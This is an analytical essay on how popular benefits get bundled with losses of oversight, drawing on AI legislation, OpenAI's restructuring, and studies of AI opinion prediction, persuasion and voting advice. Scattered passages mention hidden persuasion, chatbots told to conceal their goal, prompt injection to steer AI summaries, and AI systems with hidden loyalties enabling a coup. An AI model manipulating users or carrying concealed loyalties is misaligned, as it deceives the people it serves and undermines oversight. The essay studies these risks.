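On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would check frontier models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

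The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these limits might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. Judges would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell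 judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Evaluators would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, the critic of the June draft, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, lenient audits. Only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules, which is a serious weakness in a law about technology that changes every few months. Hashim, though, thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and the automation of AI research.

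Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put into legal language ideas the company had already published, and was written for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that the risk thresholds came from California law.

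Cimino also said the draft contained preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. If he is right, this partly explains the preemption, but not why it had to include a ban on states suspending dangerous models.

The dispute over blocking models is harder to settle because it involves two kinds of oversight. The government's power to stop a model is a check on AI companies, and a court's power to refuse the government's request is a check on the government. Cimino wants to prevent abuse of the government's power. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but thinks the government should be able to stop a model at once and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. A government seeking to control AI for its own purposes could misuse this power, while a company could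 use a slow court case to keep a dangerous model running. A short emergency order with prompt court review would limit both risks.

Critics also disagree with Anthropic about its motives. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself after an erratic administration targeted it. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Readers can't determine the motive from the draft alone, since the same clauses could come from self-interest, fear of government abuse or careless drafting.

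| Proposal | What it offered | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, June 2025 | $500 million for broadband | Suspend them for ten years in states that took the money |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on catastrophic risk; programmes for workers, research and cybersecurity | Override laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Override frontier safety laws; keep child safety laws |
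| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Override state AI laws |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluation and blocking by court order | Override laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think Democratic control could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences between states (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Amodei published another set of proposals on 30 November, which met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (*Dario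 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2026, the European Union passed a package that banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images, and postponed many of the duties in the EU's AI Act. These duties require developers of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education and migration, to manage risks, keep records and make human supervision possible. The package resembles a typical harmful bundle except in the order of events.

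The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025 to postpone these duties and simplify the law. Lawmakers added the ban later, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* notes. In the meantime, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an international scandal by making sexualised images of real women and children. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the package, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

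Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree in April but reached a deal on 7 May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. Those duties will now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, they were delayed by a year, to August 2028. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and general image and video models that lack adequate safeguards.

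The Commission didn't propose the ban, so it can't have designed the original package around it. Parliament seems instead to have attached a measure of its own to a bill that companies urgently wanted. If the bill had failed, the duties would have started on 2 August, even though many of the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. Romer and Rosenthal's argument about bad fallbacks applies here too, but in this case the bad fallback probably helped Parliament to add a protection.

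The delay and the ban could probably have passed separately. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists practical reasons for the delay: late standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. A separate ban would have had wide support, but it could have taken much longer, since the AI Act took about three years. The final votes covered the whole package, so they don't show whether any members accepted the delay only to get the ban.

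McNamara defended the delay as giving companies legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". But a job applicant rejected by a hiring system in 2027 will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, without the AI Act's requirements for records and human supervision. The package doesn't have the usual commitment problem, because the ban is permanent and the delay has an end date, but that could change if lawmakers postpone the duties again.

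### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's plans for its own structure came closer to the pattern. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that controlled the company would have received shares and spent the proceeds on health, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. But the nonprofit would also have given up control of the company, including the power to put safety ahead of investors' interests.

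Former OpenAI employees and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from losing control of the company. They argued that this control was a safeguard that money couldn't replace. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general could negotiate parts of the plan separately, and the nonprofit kept its prospect of great wealth.

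OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise the large sums it needs while the foundation's wealth grows with the company. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubt that the foundation will use its control, partly because almost the same people sit on both boards.

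The restructuring also removed the profit caps, so some of the charitable money replaced a claim the nonprofit already had to profits above them. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had entitled investors to the first $500 billion of profit. If profits reached $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $104 billion from its 26% share. If profits reached $2 trillion, it would have received $1.5 trillion under the caps but would get only $520 billion from its share. On these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if AI makes the company extraordinarily rich.

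## How AI-run institutions and AI advisers could use bundling

So far, people have chosen which benefits and losses to bundle, even when the law or contract concerned AI, but AI systems could take part too. People could use a model to work out which benefit would get voters to accept which loss. An AI-run institution could make the offer itself, for instance by paying a benefit only to those who give up the right to appeal. An AI adviser could recommend a harmful bundle to someone who asks it how to vote or whether to sign.

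There seems to be no documented case of any of these, although a party that used a model to choose its package would have little reason to disclose it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on separate parts of the process, such as predicting or changing people's opinions.

### What the designer of a bundle needs to know

AI helps someone design a harmful bundle only if that person already controls what goes on the ballot and can learn something from a model that would be harder to learn otherwise. For a simple bundle of one benefit and one loss, a model adds little to an ordinary opinion poll.

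An AI model could be more useful for the elaborate bundles that Jones and colleagues studied. Those bundles depend on whether the people who like one measure also like another, which separate polls on each measure don't show.

Suppose three measures have 40% support each, and people vote for a bundle of all three if they like at least two. If the same 40% of voters like all three measures, the bundle gets 40% of the vote. But if 60% of voters each like two of the measures and everyone else likes none, each measure can still have 40% support while the bundle gets 60%.

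### How well models predict opinions

Language models can predict some of the ways people depart from their party. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning.

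The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were also more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer proposals from their own side's candidate. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the bundle rule couldn't distinguish between them, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

This kind of accuracy is less useful to a bundle's designer than it seems. Suppose a model is right about each of a voter's opinions 75% of the time, its errors are independent, and she votes for a three-measure bundle if she likes at least two of the measures. If she likes all three, the model will correctly predict a yes vote 84% of the time. If she likes two and dislikes the third, that falls to 66%. A harmful bundle depends on voters who accept something they dislike, and their votes are harder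 to predict.

A much broader test gave weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created "digital twins", each by giving a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins' answers with those of the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

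On a separate measure of accuracy, the twins scored 74.8%. A model given only 14 basic facts about each person, such as age and party, scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The extra detail did improve the correlation, which was 0.145 with the basic facts alone. But most of the 500 questions were about personality, reasoning and spending, so we may learn little about politics from the results.

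Past votes may be more useful. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research by Small and colleagues in which models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their votes on earlier ones. A party or platform that had recorded thousands of such votes could predict its users' views better than Peng and colleagues' twins did.

Models also seem better at predicting groups than individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared a model's predictions with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions, dividing people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In 77% of cases, the model was more accurate when they asked it directly how a group's answers would be distributed than when they had it imitate members of the group one at a time.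 The imitated members agreed with one another far too often.

This method is more useful to a pollster than to someone designing a complicated bundle. It can estimate how many conservative women like each measure, but not whether the same women like two of them, and that overlap made the difference between 40% and 60% in the example above.

Other recent papers also give reasons for caution. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) concludes that language models are not yet accurate enough to replace surveys. On one question about sovereignty, a conventional statistical method was right 56% of the time, while the language models averaged 23%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a set of psychological tests in which an ordinary chatbot's predictions about a person did not improve when it was given a description of that person.

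The computer that defeated majorities in Jones and colleagues' test had every committee member's real answers. None of these studies shows that a model can supply a good substitute for those answers, though some used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may do better.

### AI systems in government

An AI-run institution could create harmful bundles on its own only if it decided which offers people received and nobody with authority over it was willing to split the bundles. No government appears to have given an AI system that much power.

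In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. A system that awards contracts could favour one company over another, but this role doesn't let it put laws to a vote or attach conditions to a pension.

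In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to compare laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. Officials hoped this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government also announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

People still decide whether an AI system's suggestion becomes law in the Emirates, but a drafting system could influence them. Ministers who receive a finished draft containing two measures may never consider separating them, and ministers who receive drafts much faster than before have less time to look for a clause that weakens oversight. There is no public sign that this has happened. Emirati voters don't approve laws, so a popular benefit there could make a change more acceptable but could not win a referendum.

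Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are already centres of power because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and control who sees what information. They point out that government agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on giving reasons and court review still assume that a human official made the decision. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much authority these systems have. If they are right about the law, people could lose some oversight without anyone proposing to remove it.

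### A payment without an appeal

A harmful bundle from an AI-run institution might look like an ordinary application form. Suppose an agency pays people $1,000 a month. Applicants who accept its AI system's decisions as final get their money within two days, while those who want to keep the right to appeal wait ten weeks and lose about $2,300 in payments.

Suppose also that the system wrongly cuts off 1% of recipients each year and that each of them loses $6,000. The right to appeal is then worth at most $60 a year to the average applicant, so most people would sensibly take the quick payment. With a million recipients, the errors would cost 10,000 people a total of $60 million a year.

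Appeals also help everyone else, because they show how often the system makes mistakes. If almost nobody can appeal, the error rate could rise from 1% to 5% without the public finding out, and new applicants would still think they were giving up $60 when they were really giving up $300. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore gain more from these waivers than the applicants thought they were losing.

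Existing law offers some protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. Under the EU's GDPR, people who consent to certain fully automated decisions keep the right to challenge the result and have a human review it. A government would have to change or evade such rules to make this offer.

The right to inspect may be easier to give away, because officials can give it up on other people's behalf. A company might offer to run a city's benefits system for free if the city's auditors agreed not to examine its model. Residents would then lose a check on the system without being consulted, while the council saved money.

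### Why citizens could lose bargaining power

People can refuse a bad offer more easily when the other side needs something from them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that most people's main source of leverage is their work, which nobody can take from them. If AI systems could do all economically valuable work, most people would have little to withhold. A general strike would stop most of the economy if people did 90% of the work, but only a tenth of it if AI systems did 90%.

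Losing paid work would also make a bundle harder to refuse. Someone with a job might turn down a state income that required her to give up her right to appeal. If the payment were her only income, she would accept much worse conditions, just as voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model approve a bigger budget when the alternative is no schools.

Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, who compete by offering the best handouts. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides on foreign policy, investment and what information people see. In effect, every candidate bundles material benefits with political exclusion, so voters can't gain a say in these decisions by switching parties.

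The same loss of leverage could make a coup easier, because its leaders would need fewer people to cooperate. In Hadshar's examples, a head of state might have the government's AI systems trained to obey only that person, or a company's chief executive might hide such loyalties in systems that the government later buys. After a harmful bundle passed, fewer officials would remain who could refuse an order to cancel the benefit or the next election.

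This argument depends on AI that can replace most workers. Hadshar would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond the systems available at the time of the interview. People who had lost their jobs could also still vote, and in a fair election they could demand both an income and working courts.

In the slow version of this process, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer influence what happens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't make this permanent, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. On their account, losing one of these options would be the most dangerous part of a bundle. For example, a city that lets an AI system set bus timetables can reverse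 that decision, unless the contract also prevents the city from hiring anyone else.

### How far AI can move opinion

An AI adviser could help pass a harmful bundle if people consulted it, it presented the bundle too favourably, and they acted on its advice before anyone corrected it. Researchers have studied the persuasion step closely.

In December 2025 Lin and colleagues published experiments on elections in three countries. In the American one, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The average shift was two or three points on a 100-point scale, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes as larger than the usual effect of political advertising. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

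The effect was largest in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American. This matters for bundling because governments often put packages to voters as ballot measures. People probably have weaker opinions about an unfamiliar measure than about a famous candidate, and they have no party name on the ballot to guide them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

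In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

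People in that study could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. An AI adviser could therefore help a bundle pass by persuading supporters of the pension to vote, without changing anyone's mind about the courts.

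In all these experiments, the AI argued openly for one side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested hidden persuasion. Participants first used a chatbot for a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views hardly changed, while a single conversation in which the AI argued openly had about ten times the effect.

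| Experiment | Participants | What the AI promoted | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | A presidential candidate | 2–3 points out of 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | About 1,500 and 2,100 | A party leader or presidential candidate | About 10 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | About 500 | One side of a ballot measure | At least 10 points |
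| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 | A position on one of 707 issues | 8.3 points with basic instructions, 10.6 with instructions to give information |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with experts | 4,055 | A policy position | About 13–14 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | Signing a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | 3,160 | The opposite of the user's view on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations when hidden, 0.36 when open |

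To apply the figures in the last row to a referendum, suppose that voters are evenly divided and their opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in one direction would move about 1.4% of voters to the other side, and a shift of 0.36 would move about 14%. Hidden persuasion could therefore decide only a very close vote, and only if most voters used the same chatbot.

Open persuasion is easier to notice and regulate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain. Before the conversation, some of them saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive. A label that only says a message came from AI may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison with experts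 that earlier research did not find that such labels make messages less persuasive.

### What a summary can leave out

An AI adviser can help a bundle pass without arguing for it. Many people will only ask for a summary, and a short one has to leave most things out. If a 200-word summary of the thousand-page budget bill of 2025 had given every page equal space, it would have had less than half a word for the moratorium on state AI laws.

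A summary can also mention a clause in words that hide its effect. "The bill raises pensions and speeds up benefit decisions" is accurate even if the decisions are faster because nobody can appeal. A user who asks only whether her pension will rise will get a correct answer that doesn't mention appeals. Fact-checkers would find nothing false in either reply, so accuracy tests like those in the persuasion experiments would miss the problem.

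Support for a package can depend heavily on which parts people hear about. In Hale's Russian experiment, mentioning the marriage clause raised support for the whole package by 26 points. An AI adviser could go further by telling each person about the part they would like most. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments added little, but their chatbots argued for a single position and couldn't choose which part of a package to discuss. None of these experiments tested an adviser that could make that choice.

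A bill's drafters might also try to influence its summary. Gudiño-Rosero simulated prompt injection attacks on AI systems that combine many people's opinions into one statement. In these attacks, someone adds text designed to change the model's behaviour. The attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the style of the text. A drafter could try something similar by writing passages that lead models to emphasise the benefit. But bills are public, so an opponent could find such passages.

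### Voting advice and shared errors

AI advice on how to vote can be useful, especially to people who don't follow politics. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 and asked which party each should have chosen. Gemini picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, the same party in about a third, and a party further from their views in 12%. The average gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

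Gemini also made errors that favoured particular parties. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters, compared with about 19% under a standard calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties. It recommended Die Linke, on the left, to 2% instead of 5%. Atkinson and Saproza can't say why, but they suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts.

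Errors like these are worse when everyone consults the same model. Suppose a million people vote on a bundle and each independently has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, with mistakes equally likely in both directions. The mistakes nearly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of only about 300 between wrong yes votes and wrong no votes. If one model instead misleads 10% of voters in the same direction and they all follow its advice, 100,000 wrong votes go to one side. This can happen by accident, but a company that wanted to cause it would need to change only one system.

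The German test also shows how an adviser could overlook a loss of oversight. Atkinson and Saproza compared voters and parties on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. A party that agreed with a voter on all three and also planned to weaken the courts would have received a perfect score. The researchers chose these issues because the survey had the data they needed, and they acknowledge that many other things matter to voters. An adviser that considers only the policies a user mentions will also miss a plan to weaken the courts unless the user brings up the courts.

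An AI adviser's bias may be hard to detect in advance. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine models read the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and voted on each. Their answers to a general political questionnaire did not predict their votes, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Some models also answered differently depending on the language of the question. A company whose model seems balanced on an English questionnaire therefore can't assume that it will give balanced advice on a real package in another language.

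Developers could have their models refuse to give this kind of advice. OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT had instructions not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended one when pressed. A strict refusal would also deprive the least informed voters of help that seems to benefit them.

### Reasons the threat may be smaller

Clodius, Turkey's AKP and the Russian government put their packages together without AI, and a large party can already afford pollsters and skilled drafters. The prediction studies suggest that AI adds little to what such a party can do in a national referendum. AI could make more difference where nobody could previously afford polling and skilled drafting, such as in town councils, small companies and local ballot campaigns.

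Small AI models are also becoming more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine by using a second model to select its most persuasive replies. This made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Residents' groups opposing a harmful bundle could use the same methods as the council proposing it.

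The effects of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI, an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. In earlier studies, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained after one month. Fading protects people from a campaign that ends long before a vote, but not from a conversation on the day they vote or sign.

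In one experiment, AI persuaded people to give considerably more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the money. A vote to end court review would likewise stand even after voters changed their minds, unless they had kept a way to reverse it.

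Competing advisers could expose a loss that one adviser left out. Gudiño-Rosero thinks that a market with many models reduces the risk of manipulation, because people can switch. Competition should work better against a missing clause than against a complicated argument, since a rival can quote the clause and anyone can check it. But people have to ask the rival first, and the software buyers in Bakos and colleagues' study hardly ever looked for outside information about licences. An adviser that people already use would therefore help more than a better one they never open, provided it warns them without being asked.

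Competition also fails if the companies that supply the models want the same thing. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides of a dispute have the best AI, its developers can influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would matter most for a bundle that weakened oversight of AI companies, because several developers could benefit from presenting it favourably.

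AI might also reduce the need to accept harmful bundles. Gudiño-Rosero wanted to help people escape bundles through personal AI agents that could learn someone's views and judge each of hundreds of proposals separately, so that she no longer had to accept a whole party programme. *Generative AI voting* emulated such representatives in American presidential elections and in a vote on city projects, and concluded that fair voting methods can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies.

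When a package is useful, a model could look for one that leaves every group better off, like the bill that combined projects for three districts. This requires much the same information about people's preferences as finding a harmful bundle. The two searches differ in the instructions a person gives the model, and a council could publish those instructions along with the packages the model rejected.

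## Detecting harmful bundles

Someone who has to vote on a package next week can't wait for proof of what its drafters intended. Five other questions are easier to answer, using the text, public records and opinion polls:

- Does the benefit need the harmful part in order to work?
- Would each part pass in a separate vote?
- Who gains power?
- Would the loss be as easy to reverse as the benefit?
- Does the publicity for each part match its consequences?

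### The questions applied to a benefits agency

Suppose a government proposes a law creating an AI-run benefits agency. The agency would pay claims within two days instead of ten weeks, but claimants could no longer appeal to a human. Applicants in the earlier example could keep their right to appeal by waiting longer for their money, whereas these claimants would have no choice once the law passed.

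Faster payments probably don't require ending appeals, because payment speed depends on how quickly the system decides a new claim, and an appeal begins only after that decision. The government might still need the money saved by ending appeals to pay for the system. But suppose 20,000 people appeal each year at a cost of $500 each, while automation saves $150 million. Keeping appeals would use only $10 million of the savings. If the government disputed these figures, it could try the system in one region with appeals in place and see whether payments arrived on time.

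Faster payments would almost certainly pass on their own. Nobody can tell from the text whether voters would also vote to end appeals, so finding out would require a survey.

The agency and the ministers in charge of it would gain power, because they could refuse more claims by changing the system's instructions and no tribunal could overrule them. The company that supplied the system might gain too, since fewer of the system's errors would be discovered.

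The loss of appeals would be harder to reverse than the faster payments. A minister could slow payments again with one instruction to the agency, but restoring appeals would take a new law, and the tribunal would have to replace the staff it had let go. People campaigning to restore appeals would also lack the error figures that appeals used to provide.

As for publicity, suppose the government's leaflet has twenty sentences on faster payments and one promising to "modernise dispute resolution". Most claimants would get their first payment about ten weeks sooner, but a wrongful refusal could cost someone her whole income, so one vague sentence is too little notice of that risk. A journalist could use software to compare the leaflet with the bill, much as *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) uses language models to extract statements about data from apps' privacy policies and compare them with the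 short labels in app stores.

These answers would make the package a harmful bundle unless the survey found that most people wanted to end appeals anyway. Even then, a majority that never expected to claim benefits might be voting to remove a protection from people who did.

### Compromises that look suspicious

A reasonable compromise can look suspicious on several of these questions. In 2014 the Swiss government proposed lowering some pensions, restricting widows' pensions and raising women's retirement age from 64 to 65. To win support, it also offered low-paid and part-time workers wider access to occupational pensions. *The Politics of Trade-Offs* (Häusermann, Kurer and Traber, 2018) found that about 60% of respondents considered lower pensions unacceptable. Some of the cuts would therefore probably have failed alone, and the wider access could have worked without them.

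But the cuts were meant to keep the pension system stable until at least 2030, and they didn't make anyone harder to remove from office. The media had discussed every element of the reform. Swiss voters had decided on pension reforms seven times in 25 years, so they could expect to vote on pensions again.

Some researchers recommend combining bills that people might reject separately. *Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion* tests this with invented laws. For example, one bill would cut jobs but protect more forest, while a matching bill would create jobs but protect less forest. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so they may reject both bills even if together they would produce more jobs and more forest.

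A peace agreement is harder to judge because it may remove a check on power. For example, rebels may agree to disarm only in return for an amnesty. The amnesty stops courts from trying them, may be unpopular, and is hard to reverse once the rebels are free. It is necessary for peace only because the rebels insist on it, and any government could claim that someone insisted on the harmful part of its package.

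It therefore helps to ask who demanded the unpopular part and what they gave up for it. The rebels give up their weapons. In the benefits case, the government itself wants to end appeals and offers in return only an improvement it could have made anyway.

### Measuring support for each part

The simplest way to find out whether a measure would pass alone is to ask people about it alone, as Russian pollsters did with the reset of Putin's terms. But Häusermann and colleagues point out that separate polls usually find high support for new benefits and low support for cuts, which doesn't show how people weigh one against the other or how they would vote on a package containing both. People may also judge a measure differently depending on what comes with it.

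Ordinary experiments have a related problem. If researchers change several things at once, they can measure the effect of the whole change but usually can't tell which component caused it, as *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* explains. A conjoint experiment avoids this, as the studies of invented candidates did, by asking people to choose between packages with random contents. Packages with a particular measure are then otherwise similar, on average, to packages without it.

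The usual result of a conjoint experiment is an "average marginal component effect". *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one component changes and the others stay the same.

Suppose researchers show people 2,000 pairs of packages for the benefits agency, so that each of four combinations appears 1,000 times. The table gives the percentage of the time that people chose each combination when it appeared.

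| | Human appeals kept | Human appeals ended |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in two days | 72% | 52% |
| Payment in ten weeks | 44% | 32% |

Ending appeals lowers the share by 20 points when payment is fast and by 12 when it is slow, for an average effect of −16 points. Fast payment adds 28 points when people keep their appeals and 20 when they don't, for an average effect of +24. With this many choices, the margin of error on each average is roughly three points.

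A government that wanted to end appeals could gain support by offering fast payments too. This bundle gets 52% support, compared with 44% for the present system and 32% for ending appeals alone. Fast payments with appeals get the most support, at 72%, but the government has left that option off the ballot.

The average also depends on which other contents the researchers include, a problem that *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) discusses. If the researchers gave fast payment a weight of 90%, the effect of ending appeals would be −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 12), or about −19. The paper also uses conjoint data to find the combination of positions most likely to win, so a government could also use such a survey to design harmful bundles.

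The 52% comes from people choosing between two random packages, so it isn't a forecast of a referendum result either. An average can also hide a minority with very strong views. Häusermann and colleagues therefore asked people both which package they preferred and how likely they were to support each one in a referendum.

In a Swiss experiment on pension reform, 1,873 people each compared five pairs of packages, drawn from 486 possible ones. Wider access to occupational pensions raised the chance of choosing a package by almost 5 percentage points, which could offset some of the cuts. Subsidising early retirement for low earners had no clear effect overall. Raising women's retirement age to 65 increased support, perhaps because people saw it as equal treatment. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume they know which parts of a package voters dislike.

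A substantial share of packages that cut pension spending by 2.3% to 6.3% had majority support, but packages with little or no compensation hardly ever did. This is good evidence that adding a benefit can win majority support for an unpopular measure. However, these measures concerned money, and people might be less willing to trade away a court or the right to appeal.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the method on AI policy, with 14,239 people judging 256,302 packages of AI rules. It mainly reports how often people chose packages with a particular feature, because this measure is better for comparing groups. In the benefits example, that figure is 42% for packages that end appeals.

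Letting people take a package apart can also help. In *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments*, participants could choose a single policy instead of a package, and later designed their ideal package. If most people designed a benefits agency with fast payments and human appeals, it would be hard to argue that they wanted the government's bundle.

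### Software that reads contracts

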